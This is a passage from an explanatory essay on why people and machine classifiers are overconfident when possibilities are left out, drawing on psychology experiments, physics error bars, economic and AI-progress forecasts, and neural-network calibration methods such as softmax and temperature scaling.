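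The theory doesn't describe people's judgements perfectly. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the total was sometimes above 100% and sometimes below it. A total below 100% is interesting for the omission account because it means some people left probability unassigned even though the two possibilities covered everything.

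### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest instead that people start by giving each category an equal probability, the ignorance prior, and then adjust too little. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how many categories the possibilities are divided into, which is called partition dependence. This effect appeared in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

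For example, a person who knows nothing about ten job candidates might give each of them a 10% chance of getting the job. If the question is only whether Ann, one of the ten, gets it, the same person may start from 50%. Grouping her nine rivals into one category has made Ann look five times as likely to succeed.

A list that leaves outcomes out is a coarse partition too, so this could explain part of the pruning bias. But it can't explain all of it. A simple model, similar to the one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treats a judged probability as a weighted mix of equal shares and what the person otherwise believes. Let $w$ be the weight on equal shares, and let $q$ be the students' underlying belief that a delay comes from something other than the battery, fuel system or engine. Four of the full tree's seven branches cover those causes,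 but only one of the pruned tree's four does, so

$$\tfrac{4}{7}w + (1-w)q = 0.468 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}w + (1-w)q = 0.140.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w \approx 1.02$, which would mean that the students ignored their beliefs and gave every branch the same share. They didn't, since they gave the battery 43.2% on the pruned tree. Something else, such as availability, must have pushed "all other problems" down. Fox and Clemen conclude, conversely, that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants can't fully account for partition dependence.

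The tendency to give every option an equal share can also raise the probability people assign to a catch-all. If our traveller adds "something else" to on time, late and cancelled, each option starts at 25%, which is far too high for a landing in another city. So people don't always give "something else" too little probability. How much they give it depends partly on how many other items are on the list, which has nothing to do with how likely a surprise is.

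Partition dependence has held up fairly well in a larger experiment. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman fixed their methods in advance and repeated four studies from a 2003 paper by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich with 603 Americans. Half the participants judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. The other half judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The first group's average answer was 31.9%, and the second group's was 26.7%. In another scenario, participants read an excerpt from a job candidate's recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chances. Their average estimate was 59.9% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 47.5% when it suggested ten.

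Most of the effects were smaller than in the original paper, and there was no consistent effect on a question about which of 30 shares would rise most. People's choices didn't change. When Ding and Feldman offered a bet on that share, 21.0% of one group and 23.8% of the other took it, whereas the original study had found 23% and 11%. Wording may therefore affect the numbers people state more than what they do. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that asking for a range of probabilities instead of a single number doesn't remove the effect.

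### Does thinking about unknowns reduce overconfidence?

The fault-tree experiments can't show that neglect makes people overconfident, because nobody knew the right answers. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with known answers, in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Answers given at 100 to 1 were correct 73% of the time, when they should have been correct 99% of the time. Slovic and colleagues think a key reason is that people don't notice how shaky their assumptions are. For instance, 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicide is more common than suicide, perhaps because homicides are easier to remember. This explanation is close to the omission account, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody prompted the participants to notice the assumption.

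Walters and colleagues tested their claim about neglected unknowns in three studies. In the first, 134 students answered ten two-option trivia questions and stated their confidence. For three of the questions, they also typed in every reason they had for being more or less sure. They later rated each reason from 1 (about something they knew) to 7 (about something they didn't know). On those three questions, the students' average confidence was 67.4% and they answered 62.2% correctly, so they were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. Each extra point on the rating scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points less overconfidence (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.4).

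Two other people, who didn't know the hypothesis, rated how strongly each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. If one-sided evidence were the main cause of overconfidence, these ratings should have predicted it, but they explained only 2% of the variation in confidence, compared with 11% for the students' own ratings of how much they didn't know.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the students rated their own reasons after stating their confidence. Someone who had just said 55% might have been more inclined to call a reason "unknown". Outsiders reading a few typed phrases had no such advantage. Walters and colleagues also acknowledge that being unsure could make people more likely to mention what they don't know, rather than the reverse.

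The other two studies therefore used prompts to change what people thought about. Some participants had to write down two missing facts that would help them choose, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" for a question about the engine sizes of cars. Others had to give two reasons supporting an answer they had rejected. This older technique, called "consider the alternative", targets biased search for evidence. The second study randomly assigned 254 students to one of these prompts or to none and asked them eight four-option questions. In the third, 250 older adults answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten more with one.

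| Study and prompt | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Study 2, list unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Study 2, consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Study 3, before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| Study 3, while listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |
| Study 3, before considering the alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
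| Study 3, while considering the alternative | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |

Listing unknowns significantly reduced overconfidence in both studies, but the 8-point reduction in Study 2 overstates the effect. Only 4.3 points came from lower confidence. The other 3.7 came from higher scores, but Walters and colleagues expected no improvement in scores and attribute the difference to chance. Participants were still overconfident by 15.5 points after the prompt, which is most of the original error.

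Study 3 gives cleaner evidence, because accuracy hardly changed and the questions were a random sample from a large pool. If researchers happen to pick unusually hard questions, random error alone can make people look overconfident. The study's weakness is that everyone answered the unprompted questions first, so practice could have lowered confidence in the second half. Practice probably explains little of the drop, since the group that considered the alternative had just as much practice and its confidence fell by only 2 points, compared with 5 for the group that listed unknowns.

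It's less clear that listing unknowns is the better technique. It lowered confidence more, and the difference was significant in Study 3. But the difference in *overconfidence* between the two prompts wasn't significant in either study, although the published abstract calls listing unknowns more effective.

In Study 3, Walters and colleagues tested whether the prompt works as a hint. Anyone asked to write down two things they don't know can guess that the researcher wants them to be less sure, and might take a few points off every answer. The prompt would then lower confidence just as much where people were already well calibrated. The study divided the question topics into two groups, using separate halves of the data so that chance wouldn't create a difference. In four topics where people were usually overconfident, including calories and atomic weights, listing unknowns cut overconfidence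 from 15.3 to 6.8 points. In five others, where people were well calibrated or underconfident, it moved the average from −2.6 to −3.9, which wasn't significant.

The correction appears selective, although the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (7.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 14.8). Listing unknowns lowered confidence by 4.3 points in Study 2, where people were overconfident by 23.5 points, and by 5.0 in Study 3, where they were overconfident by 5.5. A habit of lowering every confidence judgment by about five points would produce similar averages, which gives some reason to doubt that the correction is selective. The studies used different formats and participants, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it makes a replication designed to test selectivity especially valuable. Hu and Simmons (2022) include the technique among those that have reduced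 overconfidence, but they are citing the original result.

### Unknowns people can and cannot retrieve

Walters and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unknown unknowns by whether a prompt could bring them to mind. An intelligence analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons may know that such weapons need enriched uranium but not think to ask whether Iraq has any. This unknown is retrievable, because the analyst would recognize the gap if asked what information was missing. Someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium can't find the gap by reflecting, so for them the unknown is unretrievable until they learn more about the subject.

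Listing unknowns can therefore work directly only on retrievable ones, and Walters and colleagues predict that it will help only people who know enough to recognize what they are missing. If they are right, a prompt to list unknowns would help least the people who have the most unretrievable ones. Those people might still lower their confidence if they could reason that there must be important things they haven't thought of. Walters and colleagues describe a similar thought in a football fan who accepts that a matchup between two teams depends on factors they don't know about, and contrast it with that of a fan who wonders whether a particular quarterback is fit to play. The researchers don't know which kind of thought improves calibration more.

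The experiments also tested missing causes and evidence much more than missing outcomes. In the trivia questions, the correct answer was always one of the options. In the fault trees, the researchers removed branches that they had thought of themselves, and many participants could probably have named a dead battery or a faulty ignition if asked. Experimenters can't hide an outcome that nobody has thought of, so to find out how people handle such outcomes, researchers have to look at forecasts that people made before the surprise happened.

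## Are professional forecasters caught out by what they left out?

When physicists measure a constant such as the speed of light, they list the sources of error they can think of, estimate the size of each, and combine the estimates into an error bar. The true value must lie somewhere on the number line, so no possible outcome is missing, but any source of error left off the list adds nothing to the error bar. If the omission account is right, later and better measurements should fall outside the old error bars more often than those error bars imply.

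### Error bars in physics

They are. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared historical measurements with modern values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. The blog Overcoming Bias gives some of its figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a 98% interval, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

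In one famous case, the error bar on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, according to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US government's Climate Change Science Program. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the error bar covered one standard deviation, which should miss the true value about a third of the time. Successive recommendations also presumably relied on many of the same experiments, so the 25 years may reflect a single lasting mistake.

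Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, used a much larger collection, with about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}.$$

If the error bars were accurate and the errors followed the usual bell curve, $z$ would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

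| Measurements | $z$ above 1 | $z$ above 2 | $z$ above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |

Most of the physicists' error bars for the constants are roughly the right size, and a minority are far too short. If every error bar were too short by the same factor, a factor of about 1.6 would put 22% of pairs above 2, as in the table. But it would also put 54% above 1 and only 0.2% above 5, when the real figures are 42% and 7.8%. An incomplete list of errors would produce this pattern, because an error bar is fine when the list omits nothing important but puts no limit on how wrong the measurement can be when it does.

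In some cases, physicists later found what they had missed. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect its measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Better monitoring then showed that current leaking from the electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnets. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. Its physicists took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but false assumption about one device. At a US laboratory, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years, distorting several measurements of nuclear half-lives.

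These are omitted causes in the strict sense, and one can identify them without looking at the size of the miss, by checking whether the error analysis included trains. But we know about them because somebody found them. Bailey writes that the reasons for a failed measurement are often unknown or unpublished, so nobody can say what share of the misses came from omissions. Ordinary blunders also produce enormous errors. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true value was about 31.

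Physicists look for unknown errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions and seeing whether the results agree. Bailey shows that this process could explain the pattern in the table. The checks are more likely to reveal large hidden errors than small ones, but some large ones get through if few checks are truly independent. Few usually are, because repeated measurements share people, apparatus and theory. Close comparison helps. Six leading national laboratories had far fewer outliers than usual when they measured physical standards such as mass and length, but they did hardly better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. Agreement is also easier to achieve than accuracy, since laboratories that share a method can all make the same error.

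Calibration also did not improve as measurements of the neutron's lifetime got better. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that the errors and the error bars shrank together over time, so the true value stayed about as many error bars from the measured value as before.

Physicists could in principle correct for this by counting surprises, as the owner of the wildlife camera did, without identifying the missing errors. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that physicists who know their field's record and still don't widen their error bars are choosing to be overconfident. Perry Metzger objected that only some groups underestimate their errors, so widening everyone's error bars would throw away information from the careful ones. A uniform correction could fix the average surprise rate, but it would make most error bars too wide to make up for the few that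 are too narrow.

### Population, energy and construction

Forecasts of social and economic quantities do worse. In 1972 the United Nations projected the 1985 populations of 164 countries, with a low, medium and high figure for each. Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval and found that large errors were far more common than they would be if errors followed a bell curve.

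Before doing the calculation, he dropped the most interesting cases, 31 countries that made up nearly a fifth of the total, because the true population was at least ten times as far from the medium figure as the high or low figure was. Some of these errors came from unanticipated migration and others from governments that misreported their populations for political reasons. Both look like omitted causes, although the UN's demographers certainly knew that migration could change a population. They may have considered a wave of migrants to a particular country and thought it too unlikely to include.

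US government energy forecasts for 1990 were even further off. They covered about 180 sectors that produce or use energy. In roughly a quarter of the sectors, the error was more than 100 times the stated margin, whether the forecast dated from 1983, 1985 or 1987. Shlyakhter set these errors aside too, since uncertainty about the model's inputs apparently couldn't explain them.

Such absurd misses can happen because of how forecasters build these ranges. They run a model several times with different inputs, such as faster or slower economic growth, and report the lowest and highest results. The range reflects only the uncertainties they chose to vary. If growth hardly affects a sector in the model, the low and high figures almost coincide, however little anyone knows about that sector. The omission account therefore explains why the published ranges are too narrow, but we can't infer from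 them what the forecasters believed. They never claimed that the range had a 68% chance of being right (Shlyakhter supplied that figure), and some of them may have trusted it much less than their readers did.

Construction budgets raise a similar problem. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects, including railways, bridges and roads. Nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Omission could explain why overruns were so much more common than underruns, because most things a planner forgets, such as bad soil or a lawsuit, add to the cost. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame deliberate underestimates by people who want their projects approved. A planner who does this may know what the project will cost, in which case the low estimate doesn't reflect a mistaken belief.

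### Economists and their ranges

Economists give probabilities in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which makes it a better test of overconfidence. The Philadelphia Fed, which runs the survey, sets out ranges, such as inflation below 0%, from 0% to 1% and from 1% to 2%, and asks forecasters for the probability of each. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, the ranges run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so they cover every possible outcome.

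The economists are still badly overconfident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on Sandy Campbell and Don Moore's study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

Omitted causes might explain the overconfidence, though omitted outcomes can't. Suppose the economists reason correctly about the causes they have considered, but a cause they haven't considered sometimes moves the economy out of the range they favour. The formula from the wildlife camera example then gives how often this must happen. For forecasts made with 53% confidence to be right only 23% of the time, unconsidered causes would have to spoil 57% of them. For forecasts made with 100% confidence to be right only 67% of the time, they would have to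 spoil 33%.

The two rates differ, but that may be because economists are surest about the near future, which leaves less time for surprises. The size of the first rate is harder for omission to explain. Surprises that upset more than half of all forecasts aren't rare, and forecasters who get regular feedback could have lowered their confidence to allow for them. So even if omission first made forecasters overconfident, something else must have kept them that way.

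Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, analysed the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022. For horizons of up to a year, the forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matched the size of their errors, but beyond a year they were too confident (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). The average in Campbell and Moore's study therefore probably hides large differences between forecasts. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes this pattern to how easily people underestimate what can change over a long period. The pattern fits the omission account well, since something nobody thought of is more likely to happen within two years than within two months.

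But forecasters also get slower feedback at longer horizons, and someone who has thought of every relevant cause can still underestimate how much each will change. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) propose another explanation for biases in the same survey: forecasters trust information that only they have too much. Unlike omission, this is a mistake about evidence they already have.

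### The forecasters who get it right

Weather forecasters are the classic example of well-calibrated forecasters, and participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments also do well. The US intelligence community sponsored a four-year series of these tournaments, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and treaties. Psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran one of the teams and called their best performers superforecasters. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) found that participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years, with about 3 percentage points of overconfidence.

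These results are evidence against the strong form of the omission account, at least for causes. An unexpected coup can upset a treaty forecast, just as an unexpected shock can upset an inflation forecast. Participants could not have thought of every such event, but their probabilities were about right. Perhaps they had learned to leave room for surprises. The organisers scored every forecast, and many questions closed within months, so participants soon found out if they were overconfident.

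Good tournament scores are much weaker evidence about omitted *outcomes*. Someone has to write each question in advance and make sure its answers cover every possibility. "Will the two countries sign a treaty before 1 July?" has two answers, and the forecaster can't forget either. Suppose a forecaster in 2019 answered fifty questions about elections and oil prices and never thought of a pandemic. The pandemic would hurt their score only where it changed one of the fifty answers. They would lose no marks for failing to mention it, because nobody asked them what else might happen. The same is true of weather forecasters.

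A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on the questions they receive and still miss the most important event of the year if none of those questions was about it. Calibration scores don't measure whether superforecasters are better than other people at noticing which questions are missing.

### Experts on AI progress

Recent expert forecasts of AI progress have been too low. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in its survey expected the best score that year on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14%. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of problems from the same benchmark. The problem sets may differ in difficulty, so the 19-point gap isn't an exact measure of the error. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

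A score can be any number from 0% to 100%, so 33% was a possible answer. The experts' forecast may have been low because they omitted a cause, such as a training method they hadn't imagined, or because they knew all the relevant methods but expected them to improve more slowly than they did. The two numbers fit either explanation.

The experts' median forecast of 14% doesn't establish that they were overconfident, because a best guess is compatible with great uncertainty. An expert who gave a 90% range of 3% to 45% would have been too pessimistic about AI but not overconfident. Testing for overconfidence would require comparing the experts' ranges with the results on many benchmarks.

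If experts keep underestimating progress on one benchmark after another, unforeseen methods become a less satisfying explanation for their errors, because the experts could raise their next forecasts without knowing what the next method will be.

### What a miss can reveal

The difficulty with the AI forecasts also applies to human forecasts. Suppose two economists each give a 2% probability to inflation above 8%, and a war then pushes inflation to 10%. One had never thought of a war, while the other had thought of one and considered it very unlikely. Because their forecasts are identical, any scoring rule will give them the same score, and more forecasts won't reveal the difference if those are identical too.

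A single miss rarely shows that the forecaster's probability was wrong. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses expert warnings about bird flu to explain that a surprise makes a forecast indefensible only if the expert had called the event impossible. Even a forecast of zero doesn't show that the forecaster overlooked the possibility, because they may have thought of it and dismissed it.

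Only a record of a forecaster's reasoning from before the event can show whether they overlooked a possibility or considered it and weighted it badly. Physicists' error analyses are valuable because they provide such a record. Written rationales could do the same for economists and AI experts, but they are weaker evidence because people don't write down everything they consider. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using prompts to change what people consider, but that can't be done for past events such as the 2008 financial crisis.

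### Separating bias from noise

Statistics can separate some sources of error if there are enough forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting errors into those three parts and illustrates them with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads, which is 25%.

Suppose forecasters must give the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%. Those forecasts vary because of *information*, and they are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster with no information who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high on average and so shows *bias*. Suppose instead that the researcher reveals two results, but one comes from an unrelated coin. A forecaster who doesn't realize this will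 say 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts average 25%, so they have no bias, but some of their variation is *noise* because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

Noise makes this forecaster overconfident. When they are 100% sure of two heads, they are right only half the time. Random error is therefore a serious alternative to omission as an explanation of overconfidence.

To measure the three parts in real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues assume that an event happens when a hidden quantity $Z^*$, with a variance of 1, is above zero. A forecaster perceives a distorted version of it, $Z_0$. Then

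$$\text{bias} = E[Z_0] - E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z_0) - \text{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*).$$

They consider it arguably impossible to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event, so the method needs forecasts of many events. It must also assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Forecasters who did know would correct for them, and their forecasts would then look exactly like those of someone with less information and no distortions.

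Satopää and colleagues applied the method to the intelligence community's tournaments. Three things had improved the forecasts there: training in probability, working in teams, and identifying the most talented forecasters. In all three cases, the main benefit was a reduction in noise. (The same team reports in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise.)

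Superforecasters are steadier, but they may still succeed partly because they think of more possibilities. The method has no separate term for an omitted possibility, so an omission has to show up as something else. If a cause always pushes results the same way, as the failure of the check-in computers always delays our traveller's flight, forgetting it looks like bias. An omission can also show up as noise, as it did in the coin game when the forecaster didn't consider that one of the coins might be irrelevant.

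Omission can also look like noise even when the forecaster perceives everything correctly. A forecaster might have half the information needed to predict a series of evenly balanced events, and interpret it without bias or noise, but overlook many of the other causes. If they therefore think the part they can't predict has half the standard deviation it really has, their forecasts will be too extreme. Solving the model's equations for these forecasts gives a noise of 0.34 instead of zero and an information of 0.73 instead of 0.50. The neglected uncertainty appears in the model as a mixture of random error and knowledge that the forecaster doesn't have.

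Satopää and colleagues say they are interested in the effects of noise rather than its exact causes, and they count any random variation unrelated to the outcome as noise. Their finding that less noise makes better forecasters is therefore compatible with omission playing a large role or no role at all.

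## Why are classifiers confident about unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can test how a missing outcome affects confidence more directly in image classifiers than in human forecasters, because they can show a classifier a picture that fits none of its labels.

### Softmax and the closed list

A neural-network classifier usually computes a score for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. With $K$ labels and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of label $k$ is

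$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the wildlife camera's classifier gives a picture a score of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

A badger then walks past, and its picture gets scores of −6, −8 and −9. All three are very low, which might have been a useful warning, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The differences are the same as before, so the classifier again reports an 84.4% chance of a cat.

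Softmax builds a closed world into the architecture because the sum in its denominator covers only the listed labels. The outputs add up to one whether the picture shows a cat, a badger or random noise. The most cautious output gives every label an equal share, which is 33.3% for the camera and 0.1% for a classifier with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Softmax therefore explains why all the probability goes to wrong labels when the right one is missing, but not why so much of it goes to a single label.

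### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) partly explains why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the score for each class is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

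Imagine starting at the origin (for pictures, an all-black image) and moving outwards in a straight line through some input $x$. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of label $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k,$$

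where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed and $\alpha$ measures the distance. The label with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others, its lead grows in proportion to the distance, and its probability tends to one. The theorem requires that no two labels have the same $v_k$ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It then holds in almost every direction, the exceptions being those where two labels tie for the steepest slope.

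With two labels, the favourite's probability is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is its lead. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and the score for "dog" leads by one point for every kilogram above 10:

| Weight | Lead $t$ | Probability of "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kg | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 kg | 1 | 0.73 |
| 15 kg | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 kg | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 500 kg | 490 | 1 − 10⁻²¹³ |

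The 500-kilogram animal is a cow. If it had to be a cat or a dog, "dog" would be the better guess, so part of the mistake is reading a conditional probability as an unconditional one. But even under that condition, the training data don't justify a figure like 10⁻²¹³, because they include no animal close to that weight. The classifier is extending a pattern it learned from much lighter animals.

We can separate the two errors by comparing the ReLU network with a radial basis function network, in which each training example's effect on the scores fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives every label nearly the same probability, as Hein and colleagues also prove. Such a network would give the cow about 50% for each label. Both networks lack a label for cows and use softmax, but only the ReLU network is nearly certain. The missing label therefore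 explains why "cat" and "dog" share 100% of the probability, but "dog" gets almost all of it because of how the ReLU network's scores extrapolate.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because the limits on pixel brightness prevent a picture from being arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore took random noise images, scaled them up until a classifier was 99.9% confident, and pushed the pixel values back into the valid range. Each of four classifiers was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

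They also measured average confidence on less contrived inputs:

| Training images | Accuracy on similar images | Confidence on similar images | Confidence on unfamiliar images | Confidence on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 96.5% | 98.0% | 73.2% (photographs of objects) | 72.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 91.1% | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% |
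| Photographs, 100 classes | 68.0% | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% |

Accuracy on the unfamiliar images is zero because none of the ten labels is right. The third classifier is overconfident by about 4 percentage points on familiar photographs and by 80 on house numbers. Its confidence drops on unfamiliar images, which helps detect them, but 80% is still far above the 10% each label would get if confidence were split equally.

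Hein and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on batches that were half noise images, penalizing them for giving any class more than an equal share of confidence on the noise. The third classifier's confidence fell from 82.5% to 10.0% on noise and from 80.0% to 32.7% on house numbers. But on photographs of other classes of objects, it only fell from 76.4% to 76.1%. The camera's badgers are a problem of this last kind, because they look much more like cats and dogs than like noise.

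### Open-set recognition

Computer scientists call a task "closed set" if every class in the test also appeared in training, and "open set" if new classes can turn up. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalized the second kind of task, in which a classifier must be able to answer "unknown". They measure how open a task is by counting classes:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}},$$

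where the target classes are those the system should identify. The camera has three training classes and three target classes. If badgers are the only other animals that walk past, there are four testing classes and the openness is 7.4%. With twenty kinds of animal it is 49%. The measure ignores how common each class is, so the openness is the same whether badgers make up 1% or 25% of the pictures. It therefore can't replace $u$, the rate of surprise, as a guide to how much probability to hold back.

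Scheirer and colleagues also define open-space risk, which comes closer to the cow problem. Let $f(x) = 1$ wherever a classifier assigns an input to some class, and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the part of that territory far from any known example, and $S_O$ a large region containing both $O$ and the known examples of the class. The risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx},$$

or the share of the class's territory for which the classifier has no nearby evidence.

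For example, suppose the heaviest dog in the training data weighed 70 kg and the scale goes up to 1,000 kg. The classifier labels everything above 10 kg a dog. That range spans 990 kg, of which 930 kg are above the heaviest known dog, so the open-space risk is 930/990, or 0.94. If the classifier instead labels everything above 80 kg "unknown", the dog range shrinks to 70 kg, of which 10 kg are above the heaviest known dog, and the risk drops to 10/70, or 0.14.

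Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, does much the same thing in more dimensions. An ordinary linear classifier draws one boundary and assigns a class everything on one side of it, however far away. Their method adds a second boundary, so the class covers only the slab between the two. Tight boundaries would reject unusually large dogs, so the method minimizes a weighted sum of open-space risk and errors on the training data.

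The upper limit excludes the cow but not a 12-kilogram badger, which is well within the range the classifier assigns to dogs. Open-space risk concerns inputs far from the known examples, but an omitted class can be close to them. Where it overlaps with known classes, no boundary based on the same measurements can separate them, so the classifier can at best lower its confidence.

### Overconfidence with no label missing

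Image classifiers can also be overconfident when their list of labels is complete. Guo and colleagues tested classifiers on new images from the same source as the training images, with the same classes. A 110-layer network trained on photographs in 100 classes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A much smaller, older design with the same 100 labels and softmax had an ECE of 0.049, so the closed list of labels can't explain the difference.

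Guo and colleagues suggest that training makes networks overconfident. The usual training method penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label. Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. That confidence is too high for new images, on which the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, test error improved from 29% to 27% while the probabilities on the test images got worse. Larger networks and weaker regularization (penalties that keep a network's weights small) were also associated with higher ECE, although they don't claim to have proved causation.

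These results count against the strong form of the omission account. A defender could reply that the network has left out the possibility of its own mistakes, but that would make the account true by definition.

A simple repair removes most of the error. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. With $T = 2$, the camera's 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. Engineers choose $T$ to fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. For the 110-layer network, this scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

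### Why temperature scaling fails on unfamiliar inputs

The weight classifier shows one reason temperature scaling doesn't carry over to unfamiliar inputs. With $T = 2$, the probability that a 15-kilogram animal is a dog falls from 0.993 to 0.92, but the probability that the cow is a dog is still 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁶. Raising the temperature to any fixed value only increases the weight at which the classifier reaches a given confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore still holds after temperature scaling. The engineer also chose $T$ using only cats and dogs, so the cow had no influence on it.

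Suppose the camera's owner does include badgers when choosing the temperature, and counts each one as a mistake. On the blurry grey pictures, a temperature of about 1.9 lowers the classifier's 80% for a cat to the correct 60%. But softmax still has to distribute the other 40%:

| Animal | True frequency | Softmax output | With $T \approx 1.9$ | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
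| Cat | 60% | 80.0% | 60% | 60% |
| Dog | 10% | 13.3% | 24% | 10% |
| Fox | 5% | 6.7% | 16% | 5% |
| Badger | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% left over |

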